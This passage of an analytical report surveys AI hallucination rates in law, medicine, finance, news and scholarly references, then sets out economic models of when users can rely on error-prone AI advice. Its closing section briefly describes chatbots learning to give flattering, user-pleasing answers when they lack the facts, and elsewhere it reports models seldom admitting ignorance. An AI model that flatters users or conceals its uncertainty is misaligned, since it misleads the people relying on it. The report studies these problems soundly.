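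Feldman's client, Affable, lost the lawsuit over more than the 14 false cases. When the court ordered Feldman to explain himself, his response quoted an article about an earlier decision as if the words came from the decision itself. While he waited for the hearing, he filed another brief that cited another nonexistent case. On 5 February 2026 Failla found that he had acted in bad faith, struck his motion and entered a default judgment against Affable, so Affable lost without a ruling on its arguments. She relied heavily on his repeated errors after repeated warnings. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, decided the same month, an appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and, as Vaquill AI reports, wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming.

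MacMull then requested fees for the time he had spent on the matter. National Law Review (2026) reports that in October the judge approved his rate of $575 an hour but cut the fees by 10 percent, mainly because Feldman practiced alone and had limited means. Feldman had to pay $38,877.59.

At $575 an hour, that sum would buy about 68 hours of a lawyer's work, or more than an hour for each of the 60 cited cases. Assuming it takes two minutes to look up a case and 15 to read the relevant part, Feldman could have spent two hours, worth $1,150 at MacMull's rate, checking which of the 60 existed, and 15 hours, worth $8,625, reading them. Counting only the fee award, looking up the cases would have been worthwhile if it lowered the chance of such a loss by 3 percentage points, and reading them would have been worthwhile if it lowered the chance by 22 points. An opponent who looked up five of the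 60 cases at random would have had a 75 percent chance of finding at least one false citation.

Most lawyers who file invented cases lose far less money. Only 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers record an amount above one dollar, with a median of $3,000. Even for a lawyer certain to be caught, 15 hours of reading would cost more than losing that amount, although two hours of looking up cases could cost less. This comparison leaves out the damage to the client's case and the lawyer's reputation. It also treats all of the reading as a check for hallucinations, though a lawyer has to read a case anyway to argue from it.

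## How often AI is wrong in medicine, finance and public information

Outside law, an AI system's answer often can't be checked against a fixed record. A hospital summary has to match one patient's record, and an answer about a state benefit has to match the rule in force that day. Some researchers report the share of individual facts that are wrong, while others report the share of sentences, answers or published papers. Some also count omissions and weak sources along with made-up claims. A system with a higher published error rate is therefore not necessarily worse.

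### Hospital summaries

Epic, whose software stores patient records for many hospitals, offers a tool that summarizes a patient's notes. Bodanki and colleagues evaluated it across seven hospitals and posted their results as a preprint in 2026. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) gives the hallucination rate as 11.79 percent. The researchers built an AI detector that broke 671 summaries into their smallest separate statements, and the rate is the share of those 40,452 statements that it flagged.

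The detector flagged about seven of the roughly 60 statements in an average summary. Unless the flagged statements were concentrated in a small number of summaries, very few summaries were free of them. The article's title could therefore mislead readers into thinking that 88 percent of the summaries were fine.

The measured rate also depends on the detector's accuracy. Physicians judged 295 statements from five summaries and agreed with the detector on 96.95 percent, so they disagreed on nine. If all nine were false alarms, the true rate would be closer to 9 percent, and if all nine were hallucinations that the detector missed, it would be closer to 15 percent. Five summaries are too few to show how the detector handles unusual patients.

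On average, the tool drew on only 5.8 percent of the available notes. Omissions are likely, but because hospital notes often repeat one another, it did not necessarily miss 94 percent of the information. When the tool generated 385 summaries twice, only 37.9 percent of the pairs had the same meaning. Two accurate summaries can select different facts, so this figure isn't an error rate.

Asgari and colleagues found a much lower hallucination rate, 1.47 percent, in a test of language models that write clinical notes, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. The test used 18 set-ups, and clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences.

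The gap between 1.47 and 11.79 percent likely arose because a long hospital record is harder to summarize, the detector was stricter than the clinicians, or the Epic tool is worse. The two studies don't show which explanation is correct. The difference in units does not explain the gap, because a sentence often contains several facts and one invented fact is enough to make the sentence a hallucination. A rate of 12 percent per fact would therefore usually mean an even higher rate per sentence.

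In a ten-week trial at Stanford, a system based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote draft summaries every night for 11 hospital physicians, TechTarget reports. Made-up content was also rare in this trial, at 2 percent, according to the medical reference service epocrates. If that is a share of the drafts, only one in 50 contained any, while the average summary from the Epic tool had seven flagged statements. The Stanford system may well be better, but physicians reviewing drafts during a working day would also probably notice less made-up content than a detector that examines every statement.

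Summaries written by people contain unsupported statements too. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared physicians' and language models' summaries of 100 hospital stays in San Francisco. Twenty-two physicians rated the summaries without knowing which were which. The language models' summaries had more omissions and inaccuracies, but Healthcare Innovation reports that the physicians' summaries were just as likely to contain hallucination-type errors. This may be because physicians included things they knew about a patient but had not yet recorded in the notes. A reviewer who compares the summary with the notes will count such a statement as a hallucination even if it is true.

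### Omissions and harmful errors

Omissions were more common than false statements in both the Asgari and Stanford studies. Asgari and colleagues report an omission rate of 3.45 percent, more than twice the hallucination rate. In the Stanford study, 25 percent of cases were missing information and 20 percent contained factual mistakes.

An omission can have the same effect on a decision as a hallucination, although it is not one because it asserts nothing. If a summary leaves out a patient's bad reaction to an earlier anesthetic, a physician considering an operation is misled much as if the summary had said there was no such reaction.

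Omissions are also harder to catch. A physician can find invented statements by looking up everything in a summary, but the detection probability *m* of this check is close to zero for omissions because they leave her nothing to look up. To find them, she has to read the record itself, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

According to epocrates, many of the omissions at Stanford involved events that occurred after the overnight draft, or laboratory and pathology results stored outside the clinical notes. Others were details that the model failed to identify as important. Hospitals can address the first two causes by updating the draft later in the day and giving the system access to more data, but the third requires a better model.

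Asgari and colleagues classed 44 percent of the hallucinations as significant, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment. These made up 0.65 percent of all sentences, or about one in 155. That figure is more useful than the overall hallucination rate of 1.47 percent for someone deciding whether to rely on a note, though it leaves out harmful omissions.

TechTarget describes the Stanford summaries as having low potential for harm. Stanford physicians could review each draft and choose whether to use it. A pilot at NYU Langone Health in New York suggests that such review can miss errors. Physicians in training edited a smaller share of the AI-drafted summaries than of the physician-written ones, but senior physicians then found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts (Becker's Hospital Review, *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*).

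### Prescriptions and health advice

A prescription checker issues warnings, so it is closer to the system in the physician's example. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* tested one on 213 prescriptions. Working from the model's own knowledge, the system raised 101 concerns. Reviewers judged 42 of them to be hallucinations, each on a different prescription, so 19.7 percent of prescriptions had one. Nineteen gave wrong advice about doses, 16 described drug interactions that the package insert did not mention, and 7 concerned what the drug was for.

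A pharmacist who saw only the warnings would have found 42 of the 101 (42 percent) baseless. If her payoffs were the same as the physician's, she should still heed them, but having to call the prescriber about each one would waste about two in five calls.

The researchers then gave the model reference information about the drugs. The number of hallucinations fell from 42 to 10, or 4.7 percent of prescriptions and 11 percent of warnings. The number of warnings without hallucinations rose from 59 to 84, so the system did not become more accurate just by withholding warnings. Both versions reviewed the same prescriptions, so differences between patients can't explain the improvement. In 33 prescriptions only the original version hallucinated, and in one only the version with reference information did. Eight of the remaining ten hallucinations concerned drug interactions, mostly in prescriptions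 for more than two drugs.

Advice given directly to patients is harder to grade, because an answer can mislead without containing an invented fact. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes a test of Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok in February 2025. Each chatbot received ten questions in each of five areas (cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance), for a total of 250 answers.

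The researchers chose areas in which misinformation was already common, so the 50 percent in the title is not an estimate for health questions in general. "Problematic" is also a much broader category than invented content, and the chatbots are more than a year and a half old. The result is still a reason for caution on topics such as unproven stem cell treatments, where much of what a chatbot learned from the web was probably misleading.

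Comparable figures are hard to find even in medicine. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a literature review, included 21 sources, but only five were empirical studies or model evaluations. The reviewers did not calculate an average rate because the sources differed too much in their definitions, settings and outcomes.

### Money, tax and benefits

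The evidence on finance is thinner. Singha's study of questions about company filings used false answers that he wrote himself, so it measured how well a detector works rather than how often a chatbot errs. GPT-3.5, which invented companies' earnings forecasts in another test, is now several generations old.

The British consumer organization Which? asked several chatbots everyday questions, including some about money, and ranked the chatbots by the quality of their answers. Perplexity came first, ChatGPT second to last and Meta AI last. One error concerned the annual allowance for ISAs, which are British tax-free savings accounts. The scores rate whole answers across many subjects, so they do not show how often the chatbots make financial errors. According to TechRound, a Which? survey found that one in six people who use AI to search the web ask it for financial guidance.

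The Open Data Institute, a British research organization, ran the largest test that covers tax. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that the institute gave more than 22,000 prompts about public services to a range of models, including Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o, and compared the answers with official government sources. Many answers were correct, but quality varied widely, especially on specialized or less common questions.

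One model gave two wrong answers about who can claim Guardian's Allowance, a state benefit for people caring for an orphaned child. In one, only the guardian of a child who had died could claim. In the other, receiving other benefits for the child ruled a person out. Someone who believed either answer might never apply and so never discover the error, whereas someone wrongly told they were eligible would find out when the government rejected their application.

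The models rarely indicated that they lacked an answer. This makes the variation in quality more serious, because users get no warning that an uncommon question is riskier than a common one. The Open Data Institute also found that models given examples wrote less but became less accurate. Shorter answers are therefore not always safer, although Computer Weekly notes that long answers often added claims that government websites did not support.

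None of these tests establishes how often a current system errs on investment decisions. An investor who wants a rate would do better to test a chatbot on questions she can already answer about company filings. Results about ISA allowances or state benefits would be of little use in estimating that rate.

### News and public facts

The most widely quoted figure for news is that 45 percent of AI answers had at least one significant issue. It comes from a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC. According to a BBC/EBU guide based on the study, participants from 22 broadcasters evaluated more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news in June and July 2025.

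Josh Bersin's *BBC Finds That 45% of AI Queries Produce Erroneous Answers* (2025) treats all of these issues as errors, but many concerned sourcing, and an answer can be true without showing where its information came from. Tech.co reports that an earlier BBC test found significant issues in 51 percent of answers, but factual errors in only 19 percent of the answers that cited the BBC.

Questions with one correct answer avoid this ambiguity. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 such questions over two weeks in February 2026. Each day's questions came from BBC reports published that day, so the chatbots could not have learned the answers in training. The test therefore measures how well they find and use new information.

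In a study from May 2026, Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions on news topics. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Grok's rate was nearly 52 percent. If all four chatbots answered the same number of election questions, the other three averaged about 31 percent.

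Forum AI also says that 90 percent of the chatbots' election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. That figure is much less informative, because one questionable source is enough for an answer to fail. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, and Anthropic asked to review the underlying data. An independent sample graded by people would make the 36 percent figure more credible. The study also reports that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain factual errors. If that is right, users who judge answers by their presentation will tend to trust the wrong ones.

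Other tests check whether chatbots repeat false claims already in circulation. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested 11 chatbots on ten such claims in January 2026. The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28 percent of the time, according to its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). Chatbots did better in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), for which NPR and NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots may have improved between the two tests, but the tests also used different claims and a different selection of chatbots, so the results do not establish a trend.

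The most detailed recent test of ordinary public information comes from Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. For ten weeks from mid-July 2026, it asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions every day, which makes about 7,700 answers if every chatbot answered each time. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports mixed results. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims circulating about the more sensitive topics. The most common weaknesses included presenting old information as current and applying a rule from one part of the UK to the whole country.

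TRT Haber, a Turkish news outlet, gave examples of several kinds of error. On 15 September, DeepSeek said that Keir Starmer was still prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave £8.86 as a weekly support rate for asylum seekers, although it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. When asked when England had last won a major football tournament, several chatbots correctly answered 2025 on some days and wrongly answered 2022 on others. The women's team won in both years.

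Another error came from faulty reasoning. When asked how many migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026, Gemini answered 12,210. It had taken the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals, but not those on 1 August. The answer was wrong but based on real figures, so it is not a hallucination in the sense used in the economic models. A user who could see the calculation could have corrected it.

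Asking the same question on another day would reveal the inconsistent football answers, but not an outdated figure that a chatbot gives every time. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, thinks the main problem is that chatbots state correct, outdated and false answers with the same confidence.

Technology companies object that some tests do not reflect what the public uses. In response to a separate Full Fact analysis of false claims, OpenAI said that the testers had used a channel for software developers rather than the ordinary ChatGPT app. Google said that the Gemini models tested were out of date and that, in its own retest, its website consistently debunked the same claims. The objection is reasonable because an app may search the web when the model alone does not. But Google chose the conditions of its retest, and outsiders often can't tell which version of a model an app is using.

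### Invented references in research papers

Readers can check whether a scholarly reference exists, as they can with a legal citation, and several audits have counted invented references in published papers this way. The largest, which Topaz and colleagues published as a letter in *The Lancet*, covered 2.47 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. The Decoder reports that the audit found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, in 2,810 papers.

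That is only one reference in 24,000 and one paper in 880, but the rate was rising quickly. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the share of affected papers as one in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

The audit compared each reference with the database record for its identification number, then searched several databases for any reference that did not match. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, the automated check had a precision of 91 percent, so about 9 percent of the references it flagged as fabricated may have been genuine. The audit probably missed more fakes than it wrongly counted. According to the letter itself, *Fabricated citations*, the audit kept only references with a PubMed identifier,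 which an invented reference may not have.

A study in the journal PNAS had similar results. Deutschlandfunk Nova reports that a team from the United States and Finland examined half a million papers published between January 2023 and March 2026 and found more than 1,100 suspected fake references, with the share increasing over time. That is about one for every 450 papers, compared with one for every 610 in the *Lancet* audit. The two rates are close, given that the teams used different collections of papers.

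A third, much higher estimate comes from the journal *Nature* and the company Grounded AI. They scored more than 4,000 papers from five large publishers for suspicious references, then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. They found that 65 of these cited at least one work that did not exist, according to Infobae's *Miles de publicaciones científicas podrían incluir citas inventadas por inteligencia artificial* (2026). That is 1.6 percent of the whole sample, which would mean more than 110,000 affected papers among the roughly 7 million published in 2025.

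The share is about seven times the *Lancet* audit's figure for 2025. The *Nature* analysis included references without a PubMed identifier and covered fields outside biomedicine. The share could also be an underestimate, since nobody checked the other 3,900 or so papers by hand. The extrapolation assumes that the five publishers are typical, but some experts believe that smaller publishers do less checking and have more fakes.

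Published papers also contain fewer fake references than the manuscripts that journals receive. Alison Johnston, an editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, told *Nature* that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 manuscripts received in January because of false references. One month at one journal is weak evidence for a general rate, but it shows how many manuscripts with fake references an attentive editor can stop before publication.

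### Why fake references can increase while models improve

*The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), which *Nature* reported on in November 2026, repeated tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One of the findings dates from 2023, when researchers asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and 55 percent of the works it cited did not exist. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference, though some other models still did.

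The analysis has not been peer reviewed, according to UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references*. Its test of references also covers only short literature reviews. Queen and Zou classify hallucinations in niche subjects as weakened rather than gone, so researchers working on obscure topics are likely to get more invented references than the headline result suggests. Even so, the drop from 55 percent to almost none is too large to dismiss.

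The new analysis by Queen and Zou measured how often a model invents a reference, while the audits measured how many invented references end up in print. The number in print also depends on how many authors take references from a chatbot without checking them. Topaz says fake references have probably increased because language models, including older ones, are more widely used.

By a rough calculation, the share of papers with an unchecked chatbot reference would have had to grow about a hundredfold between 2023 and early 2026 to produce the rise in the *Lancet* audit. The calculation assumes that chatbots invented 55 percent of the references they supplied in 2023, that the average across all models in use had fallen to 5.5 percent by early 2026, and that each careless author takes one reference from a chatbot without checking it. About one paper in 1,560 would have needed such a reference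 in 2023 to produce the audit's rate of one affected paper in 2,828. About one in 15 would have needed one in 2026 to produce the rate of one in 277.

That is a hundredfold increase, but from almost nothing, and one unchecked chatbot reference in every 15 papers is plausible. If careless authors each took several references from chatbots, even fewer papers could account for the increase.

An average of 5.5 percent is also compatible with nearly perfect new models. If nine in ten references came from models that never invent any, and the tenth came from a model as poor as GPT-3.5, the average would be 5.5 percent. Many people use free or older models, and a small group of them could account for most of the fake references. The latest audits also partly reflect models that have since been replaced, because a paper published in January 2026 may contain references that its author collected in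 2024.

People may also check AI output less as models improve. An author who finds that half the references are fake learns to look up all of them, but may stop looking if only one in 100 is fake. In the physician's example, harm increased for this reason when the hallucination rate fell from 10 to 7 percent. It is unknown whether authors behave this way, and the rise in fake references is not evidence that they do, since growing use of AI alone could explain it.

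Invented references can remain in a paper even when its author knows the risk. A psychologist told Retraction Watch that she had used AI among other tools while revising a paper over five years, and that each revision introduced invented references. She said she deleted some and kept others to check later, in case they were real but hard to find, then submitted the wrong draft.

Fake references tend to stay in print once published. Topaz told Retraction Watch that the contamination "does not go away when the AI gets better". The total number of fake references can therefore keep growing even after the number added each year starts to fall. If the newest models replace the older ones, the share of new papers with invented references should fall, perhaps a year or two later.

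A real paper may not support the claim attached to it, so fewer fabricated references would not necessarily make AI citations reliable. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a test that measures these problems separately. On research questions, web search reduced the share of Claude Opus 4.5's references that were faulty from 38.6 to 7 percent, and the share of content that the cited source did not support from 83.9 to 29.5 percent. An audit that only looks for nonexistent papers would miss most of the remaining errors. Newer models probably do better, but Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) reported in September that even the most advanced models frequently cite the wrong medical papers.

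### Comparing the rates

The table lists the main rates along with what each one counts.

| Domain | System and date | Unit counted | Rate | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital summaries | Epic's tool, 2026 | Individual statement | 11.8% flagged as hallucinated | None reported |
| Clinical notes | Language models in 18 set-ups | Sentence | 1.5% hallucinated | 44% of hallucinations significant |
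| Prescription review, model alone | Locally run model | Prescription | 19.7% with a hallucination | 19 of 42 concerned doses |
| Prescription review, with drug information | Same model | Prescription | 4.7% with a hallucination | 8 of 10 concerned interactions |
| Health advice | Five chatbots, February 2025 | Answer | 50% problematic | "Somewhat" and "highly" combined |
| News | AI assistants, June–July 2025 | Answer | 45% with a significant issue | Includes sourcing problems |
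| Elections | Four chatbots, May 2026 | Answer | 36% with a factual error | None reported |
| False news claims | 11 chatbots, January 2026 | Answer | Over 28% repeated the claim | None reported |
| UK public facts | Five chatbots, July–September 2026 | Answer | Usually correct | Some errors affect entitlements |
| Biomedical papers | Whatever authors used, 2023 | Published paper | 0.04% with an invented reference | None reported |
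| Biomedical papers | Whatever authors used, early 2026 | Published paper | 0.36% with an invented reference | None reported |

The two prescription rates are directly comparable because the same model reviewed the same prescriptions. The two rates for biomedical papers are also comparable because one team used the same method for both periods. However, these rates describe the published literature rather than any particular model.

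The rates for hospital summaries and clinical notes both measure unsupported statements in medical text, so the wide gap between them probably reflects some real difference, though not necessarily one between the models. The rates for health advice, news and elections seem comparable only because all three count answers. The health test counted any problematic answer, the news study included poor sourcing, and the election study counted factual errors, so ranking the three subjects by these rates would be meaningless.

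## When the rate for the case at hand is unknown

A published rate is an average over the questions in a test, and a user's questions may be a very different mix. Suppose a system errs on 1 percent of routine tasks and 41 percent of rare ones. If 10 percent of the tasks in a test are rare, the system's error rate on the test is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 41, or 5 percent. At a firm where 60 percent of the tasks are rare, the same system is wrong 25 percent of the time. The gap comes from the mix of tasks, so a longer test with the same mix would not close it.

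### Reweighting a published rate

To find the gap between the two rates, one takes the firm's share of each type of task minus the test's share, multiplies by the error rate for that type, and adds the results. Here that gives 0.5 × 41 − 0.5 × 1, or 20 percentage points. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, builds an economic model on this effect. It implies that a system does worse in use than on a benchmark exactly when an organization relies most, relative to the test, on the tasks that the system handles worst. A firm where only 2 percent of tasks are rare would see an error rate of 1.8 percent, well below the published one.

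The mix of tasks also affects which improvements are worth paying for. Suppose a developer could either eliminate all errors on routine tasks or reduce the error rate on rare tasks from 41 to 31 percent. The first option would lower the overall error rate on the test by 0.9 points and the second by 1 point, but at the firm the reductions would be 0.4 and 6 points. Gans argues that public benchmarks hide the value of such targeted fixes, and that organizations with better information about their own work would redirect spending toward them. The same effect determines whether a firm should audit its own tasks before committing to a system. Gans also wants developers to publish results by task category, so that each user can reweight them.

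When error rates are published by category, a firm can estimate its own rate by sorting its past tasks, without grading any answers. If 60 of 100 past tasks were rare, the true share of rare tasks is probably between 50 and 69 percent, which puts the error rate between 21 and 29 percent. Grading the system's answers to 100 tasks would take much longer and give a wider range, roughly 17 to 34 percent. The sorting method relies on the published category rates being right for the firm's own tasks. Even a quick audit is worth doing only if the result could change a decision. A firm that can tolerate an error rate of 10 percent only needs to know whether more than 22.5 percent of its tasks are rare.

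Knowing which cases are rare helps even more. Suppose the hallucination rate is 1 percent for routine patients and 41 percent for rare ones, the base rate of harm is 30 percent in both groups, and 60 percent of the physician's patients are rare cases. If she trusted the test's 5 percent rate, she would follow every all-clear without checking it and gain 2.75 per patient. If she knew that the average rate for her own patients was 25 percent, she would check every all-clear and gain 4.10. If she could also tell the two groups apart, she would check only the all-clears for rare cases and gain 4.35.

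Reweighting is impossible for work that no test covers. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* compares benchmarks for AI agents with the activities that make up people's jobs. GDPval, the broadest benchmark, covered 47.8 percent of work activities, and all the benchmarks together covered 56.5 percent. If a firm's error rate were 5 percent on the work that tests cover, but 40 percent of its work fell outside them, its overall error rate could be anywhere from 3 to 43 percent.

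### Why a random question tends to fall in a large gap

Categories can't capture all the unevenness, because a chatbot may answer one question correctly and a very similar one wrongly. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) represents questions as points along a line, each with a number as its right answer. The right answer drifts randomly along the line (Brownian motion). The answers to two questions a distance *d* apart differ by a random amount with mean zero and variance *σ*²*d*, so neighboring questions have similar answers and distant ones may not.

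The system knows the right answer at certain points, which lie scattered at random with an average of *λ* points per unit of length. For any other question, it draws a straight line between the known answers on either side, which is the best estimate available to it. If the gap between those two known points has length *X* and the question lies a distance *d* from one end, the variance of the error is

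*σ*²*d*(*X* − *d*)/*X*.

This is zero at a known point and grows with distance from it, reaching *σ*²*X*/4 in the middle of the gap. It averages *σ*²*X*/6 over the whole gap.

A question that arises at random is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one, because long gaps take up more of the line. Its average error variance is therefore higher than *σ*²/(6*λ*), the figure for a gap of average length 1/*λ*. Gans illustrates this with a bridge that has equal numbers of 2-meter and 8-meter spans. The average span is 5 meters, but the long spans make up 80 percent of the bridge's length, so the span at a random point averages 6.8 meters.

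The effect is stronger when the known points are scattered at random. The nearest known point on each side of any question is 1/*λ* away on average, because the points are located independently of one another. The gap around a random question therefore averages 2/*λ*, twice the average gap, and the expected error variance doubles from *σ*²/(6*λ*) to *σ*²/(3*λ*). Gans sets *σ*² to 1 and gets the same results, 1/(6*λ*) and 1/(3*λ*).

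A user who knows only the system's average quality has to accept or reject it for all her questions. In the model, a perfect answer is worth 1, and an answer's value falls in proportion to its error variance, reaching zero at a tolerance *T*. She should adopt the system only if *T* is at least *σ*²/(3*λ*), its average error variance in use. Suppose *σ*² and *λ* are both 1 and *T* is 0.25. A test with one question from each gap would give an average variance of 1/6, which implies a gain of 0.33 per question. In use, the average variance is 1/3, so she would lose 0.33 per question.

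The doubling applies only to tests that give short and long gaps equal weight. A test that drew its questions as they arise in use would show the right average, so doubling every published error rate would be a mistake. Some tests probably overstate the error rate users would see. Artificial Analysis, for example, dropped questions from AA-Omniscience once they had become too easy, so the questions an ordinary user asks may be easier than the ones in the test.

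The doubling also depends on how irregular the gaps are. If the known points were evenly spaced, every gap would be the same length and the doubling would disappear. A developer could therefore halve the average error variance by spreading the same knowledge evenly. Doubling the number of randomly scattered points also halves the variance, but a random question still falls in a gap twice as long as the average one. Gans sees this as one reason surprising failures persist while benchmark scores improve.

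Users can gain a lot from seeing how reliable each answer is. If a system is exactly at the adoption threshold, a user who sees only its average quality gains nothing from it. According to Gans's formulas, a user who could see the error variance of each answer would use about 62 percent of the answers and gain about a third of what a perfect system would give her. Without this information, she has to learn from experience where the system is reliable. Gans shows that this is slow if tasks differ in many ways or if reliability changes abruptly from one task to the next.

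### Planning for the worst answer

The system in Gans's model always gives its best estimate, so its errors are as likely to be too high as too low, but a user may not be able to assume even that. Dworczak and Smolin assume only that an adviser reports truthfully with a known probability, which plays the role of *ρ*, and may say anything the rest of the time. The user looks for the rule that gives her the highest expected payoff if an untruthful adviser always makes the report that hurts her most. A hallucinating system is not trying to hurt her, but her expected payoff from the same rule is at least as high when the adviser is not hostile. This worst-case assumption therefore suits a user who has no idea what baseless answers look like.

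Choosing a drug dose illustrates the best rule. As before, the right dose averages 100 milligrams with a standard deviation of 20, and the system reports it exactly with probability 0.8. The physician no longer knows how invented doses are distributed, and she wants to minimize the average squared error.

A hostile system would send whichever report led her to give the most harmful dose, so her loss from baseless reports depends only on the range of doses she is willing to give. Once she has chosen that range, how she responds to each report matters only when the report is sound. Her best response is therefore to give the reported dose if it is within the range, and otherwise the nearest dose that is. The reports she takes at face value form the trust region.

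The range should include every dose between its lowest and highest. If she were willing to give either 90 or 110 milligrams, a hostile system could already steer her to whichever was further from the right dose. Allowing the doses in between would not let it do more harm, and would help her when the report was sound. She then has only the width to choose. A wider range lets her follow more of the sound reports, but it also lets a hostile system push her further from the right dose. In this example, the best range is 88 to 112 milligrams. It would be 81 to 119 milligrams if the system were 90 percent reliable, and 100 milligrams alone if it were 50 percent reliable or less, which means ignoring the system.

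| Reported dose (mg) | Best dose if inventions are spread widely (mg) | Best dose if inventions follow the true distribution (mg) | Best dose in the worst case (mg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 109 | 108 | 110 |
| 140 | 127 | 132 | 112 |
| 160 | 111 | 148 | 112 |
| 180 | 101 | 164 | 112 |

The worst-case rule follows a report of 110 more closely than the other two rules, because a hostile system would always aim for a larger error. For a report of 180, the worst-case rule stays at 112, while a physician who knew that inventions were spread widely would return to about 100. Returning to 100 would not protect her from a hostile system, which could report 112 instead, and it would waste the information whenever the report was sound.

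Dworczak and Smolin apply the same idea to a system that gives radiologists the probability that a tumor is malignant. The radiologist accepts moderate probabilities as reported but treats an extreme one as the nearest boundary of the trust region, so a nearly certain diagnosis needs support from further tests or another reader. This region can be narrow. Suppose half of the patients have a malignant tumor, sound estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, and the loss is again the squared error. For a system that is 80 percent reliable, their equations give a trust region of 33 to 67 percent, so a report of 95 percent would count as 67. Even at 99 percent reliability, the region extends only from 8 to 92 percent.

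Dworczak and Smolin prove that the user can follow such a rule, even after an alarming report, without binding herself to it in advance. For some hostile strategy, the rule is the Bayesian best response to each report, so a user who suspects that strategy has no reason to deviate. Dworczak and Smolin still recommend fixing the rule beforehand instead of deciding case by case whether to trust the AI. That is sensible for people who might be swayed by a confident answer, though the paper's model includes no such people.

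### The worst case for the physician's operation

A decision between operating and not operating has no middle option comparable to 112 milligrams, so the physician has to trust either all of the system's answers or none. With the same payoffs and base rate as before, operating on everyone who would benefit is worth *A* = 7 per patient, and operating on everyone who would suffer harm costs *B* = 27. A hostile system would give all-clears to exactly the wrong patients. Following it unchecked is therefore worth

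7*ρ* − 27(1 − *ρ*),

which is positive only if *ρ* is above 27/34, or 0.794. With coin-toss answers, the threshold was 0.588. The highest tolerable hallucination rate falls from 41 to 21 percent.

The general threshold is the larger of *A* and *B*, divided by their sum, which agrees with the result Dworczak and Smolin derive for any choice between two actions. Whatever the stakes, the highest tolerable rate in the worst case is half the rate for coin-toss answers, because a coin toss is wrong half as often as an adviser who always lies.

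| Baseless answers | Value per patient at a 20% hallucination rate | Value per patient at a 30% hallucination rate | Highest tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.6 | 1.9 | 41% |
| Always an all-clear | 1.6 | −1.1 | 26% |
| Always wrong | 0.2 | −3.2 | 21% |

A system that always reassures is almost as damaging here as one that always lies. When a physician declines to operate by default, most of the damage from a system that always lies comes from false all-clears, and a system that always reassures gives just as many. It does less damage only because it also clears the patients whom surgery would help.

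The 41 and 21 percent figures differ only because random guesses are sometimes right. A system that hallucinates 41 percent of the time and guesses at random when it does is wrong about 21 percent of the time, and so is one that hallucinates 21 percent of the time and is always wrong when it does. If the physician has measured how often the system is wrong for each kind of patient, she doesn't have to choose between the two assumptions. An overall error rate is not enough, because the result also depends on which kind of error the system makes. Following a system that is wrong for 10 percent of patients gains 3.6 per patient if it errs equally often in both groups, but loses 2 per patient if every error is a false all-clear.

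### The reliability below which advice is worthless

An untruthful adviser can sometimes cancel out all the information a truthful one would have conveyed. If there are two possible states and the adviser is truthful with probability one half, this happens when the untruthful adviser always reports the opposite of the truth. Each report is then equally likely in both states, so the user learns nothing from it.

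Making reports uninformative becomes harder as the number of states grows. Suppose a patient has one of four diseases, and a sound report always names the right one. If reliability is 30 percent, the adviser names the right disease at least 30 percent of the time, whichever disease the patient has. For the reports to be uninformative, the adviser would have to name each of the four diseases at least 30 percent of the time whatever the patient had. That would add up to 120 percent, which is impossible, so the reports must carry some information. Dworczak and Smolin prove that with *N* states the minimum reliability lies between 1/*N* and one half, depending on what the adviser knows. For an adviser who always knows the disease, it is 1/*N*, or 25 percent here.

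Reliability this low helps only users who can benefit from a slight change in belief, for instance by adjusting a dose. When the choice is between two actions, the worst-case threshold is never below one half, however many states there are. In the coin-toss model, increasing the number of states from two to four raises the physician's highest tolerable hallucination rate from 41 to 58 percent, but in the worst case the rate stays at 21 percent.

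### Answers that suit the user's beliefs

Baseless answers are more likely to be flattering than deliberately harmful. Developers train chatbots partly on people's choices between pairs of answers, so a chatbot that lacks the facts may learn to give the kind of answer people tend to choose. Hörner and Onuchic study this incentive in their model of a user choosing between an informed and an uninformed chatbot.

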